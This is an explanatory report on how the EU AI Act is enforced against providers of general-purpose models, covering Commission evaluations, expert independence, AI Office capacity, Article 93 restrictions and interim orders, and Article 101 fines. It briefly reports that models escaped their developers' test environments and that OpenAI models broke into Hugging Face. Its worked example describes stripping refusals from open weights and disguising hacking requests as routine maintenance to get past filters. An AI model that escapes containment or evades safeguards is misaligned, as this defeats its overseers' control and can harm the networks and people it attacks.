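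He does not want equally strict rules for AI straight away, because few people can do the work and many of them work for the companies. Until August 2028 he would let experts come directly from a provider, as long as they cut their current ties. After that, he would exclude anyone who had a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months. This order seems sensible, because barring everyone with recent experience of frontier models might leave the Commission with nobody who could run the tests.

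Uuk also proposed barring experts from working for a provider for 12 months after an appointment, so that they would have no reason to please a future employer. Article 3 contains no such ban. The experts' duty of professional secrecy protects what they learned, but it does not stop them from being lenient with a company they hope to join.

A provider may send the Commission "reasoned observations" if it thinks an expert is not qualified or not independent. Getting the expert removed this way will be hard, because the observations must "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert fails the criteria. Even if they do, the Commission may, but need not, end the appointment. The clause also refers to the wrong paragraph of Article 3, but its meaning is clear.

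The Commission accepted some of the criticism between the draft and the final text:

| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Final text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the access decision | Technical means, components and conditions | Also tools and a time limit; may set minimum technical requirements |
| Logging | The Commission may have the provider "disable and remove" it | The Commission may have the provider disable it |
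| Contracts between experts and providers | Previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |
| Declaration of interests | Not required | Required from every expert |
| Removing an expert | No rule | Allowed if independence comes into serious doubt, security lapses, or the provider proves its objection |
| Choosing experts | An open selection procedure, with exceptions | A call for expressions of interest and an optional standing list, with the same exceptions |
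| Length of the evaluation | No rule | No rule; the time limit covers only when access must begin |
| Publication of the results | No rule | No rule in the chapter on evaluations |

### One evaluation from decision to finding

Suppose the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model releases it on 1 October. On 2 November the scientific panel sends a qualified alert that the model may be much better at breaking into computer networks than its provider believes. The AI Office consults the Board, and on 23 November the Commission adopts a decision that gives the provider two weeks to provide access to the model. Testing runs from 7 December to 1 February. The Act does not prescribe any of these intervals.

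The AI Office first has to choose which risk to test. The alert concerns cyberattacks, which are among the easier risks to test. Testers can build a simulated network and use software to record whether the model got in. A test of manipulation needs human volunteers, and a test of help with biological weapons needs specialists who can judge whether the model's instructions would work. A full evaluation of every systemic risk would therefore require several projects with different staff.

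The AI Office must then decide how much access to request. An interface is the cheapest option and shows what customers can get out of the model. With the weights, testers could train away the model's refusals and see what it can do without them. But at two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the AI Office would need at least ten to load the model. It would also hold a copy of the weights, which criminals and foreign governments would like to steal.

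A good compromise would be to test on the provider's servers with the access its employees have. The testers could run each task twice, once on the version that customers use and once on a version without safeguards. Uuk recommended that the Implementing Regulation mention both versions, because tests of the released one can miss abilities that a user might later unlock. The final text doesn't mention them, but a provider must give access to every element of the model needed for the evaluation.

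The AI Office could write the tests with its own staff, which would keep the questions secret and build experience within the Office. Contractors who already have a simulated network could start sooner. In this case, the Office might appoint two members of the scientific panel to design the tests and have its own engineers run them.

How long to test depends partly on how fast the model can process tokens. If the testers set 200 tasks, give each of two versions of the model ten attempts at every task, and allow 500,000 tokens per attempt, the total is 2 billion tokens. Processing them takes about 33 hours at a million tokens a minute. Under a limit of 20,000 tokens a minute, it would take almost ten weeks, which is longer than the test period. This is why the Commission can specify throughput in its decision.

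Testers need more runs to detect rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in a thousand runs, 100 runs have about a 90% chance of missing it, and testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Designing good tests also takes time, and faster chips do not shorten that work. Uuk reports that outside evaluators broadly agree that a thorough evaluation depends on how long they have access to the model.

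Suppose the version without safeguards gets into 30% of the simulated networks, but the provider reported 5% in its Model Report. The provider may have tested carelessly, which could breach its duty to evaluate the model. Or the AI Office's engineers may have found better instructions for the model, in which case the provider did nothing wrong but the risk is still higher than the provider thought. The AI Office would need to see how the provider ran its tests to tell which explanation is right. It could then close the matter, ask for more information or move towards measures under Article 93. If the AI Office found nothing, the result would cover only this risk, the versions it tested and the methods it tried.

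### Whether the AI Office can do it

In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. This suggests that the unit is better prepared to test models for hacking risks than for biological ones.

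As a rough guide, suppose that ten of these people worked only on evaluations, in two teams of five, and that testing one model for one risk took three months. They would finish eight tests a year, enough to test two models for the four risks that the Code always requires providers to assess. The other 30 would still have to read Model Reports, deal with incidents and analyse replies to requests for information. With this staff, the AI Office could test a few models closely but could not check every major release.

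Pour Demain's target of at least 160 people for supervising models by 2030 looks reasonable by comparison. In August 2026 the AI Office had 72 people working on regulation, compliance and AI safety together, and some of them also dealt with products. The 38 extra posts the Commission wants for 2027 would bring the total to 110.

Reports differ on how far that expansion has gone. McNeil described it on 31 July as already under way, while Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* mentions plans for 40 contract positions in two of the Office's units. These may be the same posts at different stages of hiring.

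The AI Office has had trouble with funding and recruitment from the start. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) compares the Office's €46.5 million with the £100 million with which the United Kingdom launched its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. At least two people had left the AI Office for the British institute that year. The Office had no head of AI safety from its creation in June 2024 until Matthieu Delescluse took the post in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

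The Office also had no lead scientific adviser at that point, although it had advertised the job as focused on testing and evaluating general-purpose models (Euronews, 2025). Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, took the job around the time enforcement began (University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*). The two most important posts for Article 92 were therefore filled by August 2026, but Abate had little time to prepare.

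The scientific panel includes people with experience in areas such as frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that escape control or become hard to monitor. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can check a member's ties to a provider. The Implementing Regulation does not require the Commission to publish declarations for other experts it appoints.

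Testers also need secure environments in which to run the models. The German trade site etailment, citing Heise, reported that the Commission was building its own and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission gave no details or date. Such environments are hard to make secure. In 2026, models from both companies got out of test environments that their own developers had set up. Until the Commission's environments are ready, the AI Office will probably have to test the most capable models on the providers' servers.

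### Evaluators who stay inside the company

The AI Office is also working out what to ask of outside evaluators. It has held a workshop on the baseline qualifications they should have, and will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, uses this term for evaluations in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

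An ordinary evaluation examines a model at one moment. An embedded evaluator could watch a company for months and see, for instance, whether its engineers ignore alarms or give an unreleased model more freedom than its safety framework allows. But evaluators who work beside the company's staff every day may come to share their views. The AI Office therefore asks whether evaluators should rotate and whether they need a cooling-off period.

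It also asks what evaluators should be able to see, including training data, incident records and models that the provider uses only internally. It asks who should settle disputes over the scope of the work, on what grounds a provider may black out parts of a report, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade evaluators. Most of these questions make the most sense for evaluators who have access by agreement with the provider.

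The Commission could use Article 92 to compel part of an embedded evaluation. It can demand employee-level access to a model, and neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation limits how long a test may last. But it would need Article 91 to get documents, and Article 92 does not mention access to staff. If the company has never released the model, the Commission would also face the dispute over whether the Act applies. The workshop collects expert opinion and will not change these rules.

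### Access to the strongest models in 2026

No public source reports an Article 92 evaluation. Virkkunen mentioned none when she described the state of enforcement on 9 November (ECO), and the open letter to EU leaders later that month still urged the Commission to move on to evaluations. Uuk's newsletter account of the Board's November meeting mentions no consultation about one either. The Commission does not have to announce an evaluation, so it could have begun one, but there is no evidence that it has.

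In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, and offered it only to a small group of mainly American companies. The Commission was refused access and spent weeks trying to get it. In May OpenAI agreed to share a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office as well as with governments and businesses, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI presented this as a way to help Europe defend itself. Officials can learn a good deal about what a model can do by using it to find holes in their own networks, but that does not amount to testing the model's risks.

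The Commission said in May that once its powers began in August, it would ensure it got access to Anthropic's Mythos model if needed. By 1 June Anthropic had decided to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The handover then took more than three months. Part of the delay arose because European officials had to set up a secure way to use the model (Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

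ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)), but did not get the newer version, 5.1, according to Techzine. ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*), so it is unclear whether ENISA can test the model without its safeguards.

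Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to test models. The Next Web presents these tests as an early example of the Act at work under Article 55, but that article sets duties for providers. The Commission does not appear to have used its Article 92 power, which it had held for more than five weeks when ENISA's access to Mythos was confirmed. The prospect of a formal decision may have helped persuade Anthropic, but the company had agreed in principle two months before the Commission had the power.

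ENISA's results could give the AI Office good reason to open its own evaluation. They can't replace one, because Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk.

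## Requiring mitigations or taking a model off the market

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to correct a breach, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Implementing Regulation adds an interim measure, an urgent order that can keep a model off the market before the Commission has opened a case for a fine. Press reports up to early December 2026 mention no requested measure, binding commitment or interim order, but the Commission does not have to announce a request, so it could have made one privately.

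### What the Commission can request

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate".

| Point | What the Commission may request | Further condition | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None | All general-purpose models |
| (b) | Mitigation measures | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level | In practice, systemic-risk models |
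| (c) | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | None | All general-purpose models |

Point (a) concerns the duties of every model provider. The Commission could use it to make a company publish the summary of its training data, give its customers better documentation or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which sets the extra duties for systemic-risk models, such as cybersecurity. Christoph summarises Article 93 as a power to make a provider comply with its obligations, which is broader than the text.

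A provider that keeps the weights of a systemic-risk model on a poorly protected server probably breaches Article 55, and the Commission can fine it. But the Commission can't use point (a) of Article 93 to demand better security. It would have to evaluate the model first and then request mitigations under point (b), or go straight to restricting or withdrawing the model. On paper, the Commission therefore needs less evidence to take the model off the market than to request better security. The legislators may have wanted every systemic risk to go through point (b), which requires more evidence, but Article 93 doesn't explain why point (a) leaves out Article 55.

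The Commission can request mitigations only after an evaluation by the AI Office or its appointed experts, so a university's experiments and a provider's own Model Report are not enough. The Act does not define "serious and substantiated concern". On an ordinary reading, "serious" refers to the possible harm and "substantiated" to the evidence, so one alarming answer from a chatbot would not be enough, but repeated successes in a well-documented test might be. The Commission does not have to show that the provider broke a rule, so a company that met all its duties can still receive a request if the tests reveal a danger it had missed.

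Withdrawal has the most serious consequences for a provider, yet Article 93 requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". Taken literally, the Article would allow the Commission to ask a company to withdraw a small general-purpose model because the company has no copyright policy.

A provider would probably argue that the Commission can demand withdrawal only when other measures have failed, because otherwise it could avoid the evaluation it needs to request a mitigation, such as a better filter, by demanding withdrawal instead. The Commission could reply that the legislators included the evaluation condition in point (b), on mitigations, but not in point (c), on withdrawal, and that it can't wait for months of testing in an emergency. The text favours the Commission. However, EU law requires its measures to be proportionate, so it has to choose the least burdensome one that works.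 Withdrawal would rarely pass that test if the Commission had little evidence of danger and had tried nothing milder. The choice between the two readings therefore matters most in urgent cases, when there is no time to try anything else.

### Why a provider cannot ignore a "request"

Measures under Article 93 are framed as requests, but a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists this as a separate ground for a fine. The Commission would have to show that it made a valid request and that the provider did not carry it out.

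A fine is also the only way the Commission can enforce Article 93 measures. It can't switch off a model itself, and neither article lets it order internet companies to block one. A provider with no staff or assets in the EU might ignore the request, and the Commission could find it hard to collect the fine.

Unlike the articles on information and access, Article 93 does not list what a request must contain. Article 94 partly makes up for this by giving model providers the rights in Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, the general law on checking products sold in the EU, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, a law firm's copy of the text. Article 18, headed *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure, communicate it without delay and tell the company how to challenge it. The authority must also give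 the company at least 10 working days to be heard before it takes the measure, unless the matter is too urgent.

The Commission sets the deadline for carrying out a measure. Under Article 13 of the Implementing Regulation, it must take account of all the interests concerned, and it may extend the deadline if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons.

### Closing a case with commitments

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during that dialogue, the Commission may adopt a decision that makes them binding and declares that there are "no further grounds for action". The provider avoids a harsher measure, and the Commission gets a remedy without having to prove a breach or, under Article 93, carry out an evaluation. Commitments are therefore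 the simplest way to deal with the poorly protected server, provided the company cooperates.

Christoph compares this with the commitments procedure in EU competition law, but competition law has two safeguards that Article 93 lacks. In a competition case, the Commission must publish a summary of the company's offer and invite comments before accepting it. Article 93 requires no publication, so outside researchers may have no chance to point out that a promised filter is easy to bypass. Competition law also lets the Commission fine a company simply for breaking its commitments.

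Article 101 does not list broken commitments among its grounds for a fine. The Commission could argue that its decision to make the provider's commitments binding turned them into a requested measure, although Article 93 treats the two separately. Fining the provider for the underlying breach of Article 55 would be safer, but the Commission would then have to prove that breach. Article 101 does, however, require the Commission to take commitments into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

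Under Article 6(2) of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission may reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks binding commitments or supplied incomplete or misleading information, if earlier measures prove ineffective, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. CCIA Europe, which represents computer and internet companies, asked the Commission in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) to reopen cases only when it finds significant new evidence. The Commission dropped the words "at any time", which PPC Land had quoted from the draft, but the grounds it lists are still only examples. A provider that improves its model every few months can't treat a closed case as permanently settled, since each improvement may change the risk.

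### The urgent order

Article 5(3) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures against a provider, including one that prevents it from making a model available on the market. The Commission must do this by formal decision, and it has to meet these conditions:

- It has not yet opened proceedings for a fine.
- The matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.
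- It has made a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach unless the provider can rebut it.

"Making available" covers every commercial supply of a model, including the first. The Commission could therefore use an interim measure to stop a launch, or to stop the sale of a model released a year earlier. Uuk had asked for explicit confirmation that the power extends to models already on the market. The Commission didn't add it, but the definition is hard to read any other way.

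Uuk also wanted the power to order interim measures to continue after proceedings begin, because investigations of complex models take a long time and the public could be exposed to harm in the meantime. The Commission kept the limit. If it opened proceedings over a missing safety test and learned a week later that criminals were using the model to attack hospitals, it could no longer order an interim measure in that case and would have to use Article 93. The regulation also doesn't set a maximum duration for interim measures or specify what happens to them when proceedings begin.

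A 2026 competition case shows how the Commission normally handles interim measures. After Meta barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, the Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025. It sent Meta its objections in February 2026 and further objections in April, then adopted its decision on 9 June, according to *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, a note by the law firm Steptoe. The Commission ordered Meta to restore the rivals' access (EUbusiness, *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals says EU*), about four months after first sending Meta its objections.

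Article 5(3) does not require the Commission to send any objections first. The provider can comment on preliminary findings and see the file only later, in proceedings for a fine. The standard of harm is also lower, because Article 5(3) requires only serious damage, while in competition cases the Commission has to show a risk of serious and irreparable harm.

### Whether the Commission had the power to create it

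The Act's articles on models don't mention interim measures. The Commission based the Implementing Regulation on Article 92(6), which lets it set detailed arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which lets it set detailed arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. The regulation's recitals don't explain why these provisions are enough to support an order that keeps a model off the market.

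The best defence of the interim power relies on Article 93 of the Act, which already lets the Commission demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, even without urgency or a breach. An interim measure requires both urgency and an apparent breach, so on this view the Commission has only set out a narrower, faster version of a power that the legislators gave it. Article 94 supports this argument because it extends the Market Surveillance Regulation's exception for urgent measures to model providers, and the Commission used much the same words to describe urgency in Article 5(3).

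Competition law also provides a precedent. In its 1980 *Camera Care* order, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures even though the competition regulation of the time did not mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission's power to end infringements could become useless if a company did lasting damage before the final decision. The same reasoning applies to a model that could help criminals shut down a power grid within days. Uuk supports the power to order interim measures on similar grounds, arguing that failures in a model can spread quickly to the companies and people who use it, and that the precautionary principle in EU law allows authorities to act before they are certain of the harm.

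CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete the power. It argued that the Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation allow such measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation can't extend the law it implements. The Court took a similar view of implementing rules in general in a 2014 judgment on EURES, the EU's job-search network, where it held that the Commission may not amend or supplement a law when implementing it.

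The wording of the two legal bases supports CCIA Europe. Article 92(6) covers only evaluations. BSA (2026), an association of business software companies whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, called Article 92 "an evaluation power, not an intervention power". It was objecting to a different part of the draft, but the point also applies here. Article 101(6) covers proceedings for a fine, but the Commission can order an interim measure only before those proceedings begin. Article 93, the only article on models that covers withdrawal, does not authorise the Commission to adopt implementing rules. The EU's laws on competition, online platforms and digital markets all include an express power to order interim measures, so the legislators could easily have written one into this part of the Act.

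*Camera Care* also helps the Commission less than it first appears to. In its 1984 *Ford* judgment, the Court annulled an interim measure because it went beyond what the Commission could have ordered in its final decision. Under Article 101(1), the Commission can only impose a fine, so an interim order to keep a model off the market would go beyond any final decision in those proceedings. The Commission would have to link the order to its power to withdraw a model under Article 93 instead. That works if it can withdraw a model without trying other measures first. If withdrawal is a last resort, the interim measure would give the Commission a power that the Act does not.

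CCIA Europe's complaint that providers have no right to be heard is weaker. As a fallback, it asked the Commission to add the rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, but Article 94 of the Act already gives model providers these rights. Under Article 18, an authority that takes an urgent measure without a hearing must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. CCIA Europe also wanted the rules to require the Commission to have evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission did not add this requirement, and the final conditions closely follow the draft described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

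On balance, an order that relied on Article 5(3) alone would be vulnerable in court. The Commission would be safer if it also named Article 93(1)(c) and gave the provider a hearing, even a short one. Naming Article 93(1)(c) would also strengthen the basis for a fine, because Article 101 penalises failure to comply with a measure under Article 93 but doesn't mention interim measures. A provider that ignored an order based only on Article 5(3) could argue that the Commission may fine it for the underlying breach but not for ignoring the order.

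### What restriction, withdrawal and recall mean for a model

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, which are finished products. Withdrawing a system means preventing further supply. Recalling it means getting it back from the businesses that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. The Act does not define restriction, but the natural meaning is a limit on who can get the model, in what form or on what terms. The table applies these definitions to models.

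| Measure | Model served through an interface | Model with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The provider limits the model to vetted customers or turns off certain functions | The provider can limit new downloads from its own site |
| Withdrawal | The provider stops supplying the model in the EU | The provider removes the file from its own site, but copies elsewhere remain |
| Recall | The provider cuts off existing customers | The provider can only ask people to delete their copies |

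A provider that runs a model on its own servers could probably carry out any of these measures within hours. For such a model, withdrawal and recall are almost the same, because customers need the provider's servers for every answer. The measures take longer if the provider also sells the model through other companies. BSA points out that providers often distribute models through cloud platforms and other intermediaries whose infrastructure they don't control. The provider would need contracts that let it stop those sales too.

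Withdrawal is also limited because the Commission's power covers only the EU market. A provider could comply by blocking European customers and leaving the model online everywhere else. That would help if the model manipulated its users, since fewer Europeans would talk to it. It would do much less against cyberattacks, because a criminal outside the EU could still use the model to attack a hospital in Madrid. Requiring a mitigation may protect Europeans better in such a case, because the provider might well install an improved filter for all its customers rather than maintain a separate European version.

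A provider that releases a model's weights openly gives up most of its control over the model. The weights of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without an internet connection, train away its refusals and pass it on. According to BSA, an open model may be running in thousands of deployments across the EU after the original provider has stopped hosting it. CCIA Europe warned that interim measures might be technically unworkable for such models. The Commission also cannot use Article 93 to order a repository such as Hugging Face to delete its copy, because the article covers only providers.

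A provider asked to recall open weights could delete them from its own pages, ask repositories to do the same, and warn the users it knows about. If copies survived despite these steps, the Commission would struggle to show that the provider had failed intentionally or negligently.

The best time to stop a dangerous open model is therefore before its release, when the Commission has the least evidence. The AI Office may have seen only an estimate of the model's training compute and a safety framework, and it can't request mitigations without an evaluation. The remaining options are a restriction under Article 93 or an interim measure. An interim measure would require apparent evidence of a breach by a company that has not yet released the model, and lawyers disagree about which duties apply before release.

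### Firms that have built on the model

Article 93 gives companies that build products on a model no right to take part in the dialogue or to be heard before the Commission restricts the model. Suppose 300 clinics use a program that relies on a model to summarise patient records. If the provider has to withdraw the model because of its hacking capabilities, the program stops working, even though the clinics never used the model for hacking. PPC Land raised the same concern about advertising campaigns that depend on third-party AI tools.

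CCIA Europe argued against any interim measures because of their effect on such companies, but that effect is a better argument for narrow measures. The Commission could ask the provider to stop the model from running commands on other computers but let it continue to summarise text. It could also bar new customers at once and give existing ones a month to switch. Narrow measures like these would also be easier to defend as proportionate.

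A firm that runs open weights on its own servers could keep using them after a withdrawal, but it might no longer receive updates or security fixes. If the firm has modified the model so heavily that it counts as the provider of a new one, the Commission would have to send the firm a separate request. Firms that access a model through an interface can reduce the damage by testing a second model in advance. They can also ask for a contract that requires the provider to warn them of any measure, although in an urgent case the warning might come too late.

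### One case from finding to restriction

In the earlier example, the AI Office finished testing the 400-billion-parameter model on 1 February. Without its safeguards, the model got into 30% of the simulated networks, although the provider had reported 5%. Suppose the version on sale got into 2% when testers asked directly, but 18% when they disguised their requests as routine maintenance. The provider offers the model only through an interface. The Act does not prescribe any of the dates below.

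| Date | Step | What the Commission needs | How the step could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | The AI Office concludes that the results raise serious and substantiated concern | Repeatable results, and reasons to think that real networks are about as vulnerable as the simulated ones | The provider shows that the simulated networks lacked ordinary defences |
| 22 February | The AI Office opens a structured dialogue | No particular evidence, though the test results give the provider a reason to negotiate | The provider offers nothing, or talks for weeks while the model stays on sale |
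| 5 April | The Commission makes the provider's commitment binding: within 30 days, disguised requests will succeed in less than 3% of tests | Evidence that the promised filter can work, and a way to check it | The provider promises only its "best efforts", which are hard to measure |
| 19 May | An outside evaluator tests the new filter and finds a success rate of 11% | Tasks that are as hard as the original ones but that the provider has not seen | The provider argues that the new test was harder |
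| 24 May | The Commission proposes a restriction and gives the provider 10 working days to respond | Exact grounds, including why a milder measure would not be enough | The Commission skips the hearing although the case is not urgent |
| 14 June | The Commission requests that, from 21 June, only vetted security firms may use the model to run commands on other computers | Evidence that this function causes the risk | Criminals pass the vetting, or the provider ignores the request and the Commission can only fine it |

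The restriction takes effect 20 weeks after the end of testing and almost nine months after the model's release. Trying to solve the problem by agreement took up more than half of those 20 weeks.

In May the provider could object by citing the Commission's April declaration that there were no further grounds for action. The Commission would reply that the declaration depended on the provider keeping its promise. Article 6(2) of the Implementing Regulation supports this reply only indirectly, because it concerns reopening proceedings for a fine, and the Commission never opened any here. The Commission could have avoided the argument by stating in its April decision that the declaration would lapse if the filter missed the 3% target.

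If the Commission had thought in February that the danger was too great to spend months in talks, it might have ordered an interim measure within days. The gap between the provider's 5% and the AI Office's 30% could suggest a careless evaluation, which would breach Article 55. But if the provider had used accepted methods and reasonable safeguards, the Commission might be unable to show even an apparent breach, however dangerous the model was. It could still have requested a temporary restriction under Article 93, which does not depend on a breach, and heard the provider's case afterwards.

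## Fines, rights of defence and review by the Court

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider has a right to see the evidence and reply before the Commission imposes a fine, and can ask the EU courts to cancel or reduce it. No fine is publicly known yet, so judgments on similar rules in competition and data protection law are the best guide to how Article 101 will work.

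### What the Commission can fine

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the Act's rules for general-purpose models, for example by releasing a systemic-risk model without testing it
- fails to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
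- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The last three grounds do not depend on the first, so the Commission could fine a provider for refusing to let the AI Office test its model, even if the model is safe.

A company can be negligent even if its directors did not know about the infringement. In its 2023 *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment on data protection fines, the Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement. If the Court reads Article 101 of the AI Act the same way, an engineer who skips a required test to meet a launch date can expose the whole company to a fine. Legal advice is not a safe defence either, since the Court held in *Schenker*, a 2013 cartel case, that a company could not escape a fine on the ground that a law firm had told it its conduct was lawful.

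That could matter in the dispute over unreleased models. A company that did not report an incident during testing, because its lawyers thought the Act did not apply, would do better to point to the Commission's own statements. The Commission has defended a wide reading of the Act, but an official also said it would not apply the rules during testing unless the model got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Italian site expects this reading to lead to the first legal disputes over the Act.

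The date of a breach could also affect whether the Commission can fine a provider, because Article 101 has applied only since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't fine it for the intrusion. The Commission could reply that the legislators had published the penalty in 2024. Its case would be stronger if it fined OpenAI for any inadequate safeguards still in place after 2 August.

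### The maximum fine

A fine cannot exceed 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when that turnover is above €500 million.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
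| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The fixed limit of €15 million could be severe for a small developer, since a start-up with €5 million in sales could be fined up to three times its turnover. For AI products, the Act caps fines on small companies at the lower of the two limits. Article 101 has no such rule, so a start-up would have to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate.

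In competition law, the "preceding" year is normally the one before the Commission's decision, not the one before the breach. If the same applies here, the maximum fine for a company whose turnover grows from €2 billion to €20 billion during an investigation would rise from €60 million to €600 million. Article 101 also leaves open whether a parent company's turnover counts when the provider is a subsidiary, and whether two separate breaches can lead to two fines, each up to the cap.

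### How the Commission sets the amount

The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation contains a formula for calculating it. For competition cases, by contrast, the Commission has published guidelines under which it starts from a share of the company's sales of the product concerned and multiplies it by the number of years the infringement lasted.

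In the earlier example, the Commission asked the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model to ensure that, from 21 June, only vetted security firms could use it to run commands on other computers. If the provider has a turnover of €20 billion and ignores the request, the maximum fine is €600 million. But a provider that complied two weeks late should pay far less than one that held out for a year while criminals used the model.

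The Commission must also take account of commitments that the provider made under Article 93 or in a code of practice, but the text does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. According to the news site PYMNTS, the Commission has indicated that it may "favourably take into account commitments made in the Code of Practice". A discount makes more sense for a signatory that followed the Code and made a mistake elsewhere than for one that broke the commitment it wants credit for.

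### Fines without daily penalties

A periodic penalty payment is a sum, often set per day, that a company owes until it complies. Article 101 mentions such payments when it lists the factors for setting an amount, and the Implementing Regulation mentions them in its rules on limitation periods. But the sentence in Article 101(1) that gives the Commission its power covers only fines.

The Commission therefore probably cannot impose daily penalties on a model provider. In its 1984 *Könecke* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis, and a passing reference hardly meets that standard. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the legislators have since expressly provided for periodic penalty payments in the rules for AI products. The references to such payments in the rules for models may be left over from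 another law or an earlier draft.

A single fine is less effective against a company that keeps refusing. If the provider in the example paid the fine but still ignored the restriction, the Commission would have to start a new case over the continued refusal.

### From opening to decision

The Commission can use its other powers before it opens proceedings for a fine under Article 5 of the Implementing Regulation, so it may already have most of its evidence by then. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to announce that it has opened proceedings, and it sets no deadline for finishing the case.

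If the Commission still thinks a fine may be justified, it sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, up from 14 in the draft of March 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Companies in competition cases get four weeks and can also ask for an oral hearing. The Implementing Regulation does not provide for a hearing.

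The reply can be at most 50 pages. At the permitted 4,700 characters per page, that is roughly 40,000 words, which should be enough for the argument. Evidence can go in annexes, which don't count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are of proportionate length. A Chinese developer would have to translate its Chinese-language documents into an official EU language.

The filing rules contain a few traps:

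- The Commission may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline, and a document counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement.
- Someone must sign each digital document with a qualified electronic signature, which requires a certificate from an approved service.
- A file that contains malware counts as not received. A provider defending its tests of a model's hacking abilities could easily include some by accident. The Commission must let it correct the problem within a reasonable time.

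The provider can also ask for more time, but it must do so before the deadline and give reasons.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, that company may comment before the Commission closes it. The Commission may reopen the case later.

### Who can see the evidence

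The provider can ask for access to the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. It then gets every document that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out. A limited number of lawyers, economists and technical experts, chosen by the provider but not employed by it, can normally see the whole file without redactions. The provider gives the Commission their names in advance, and they may not show the provider what they read.

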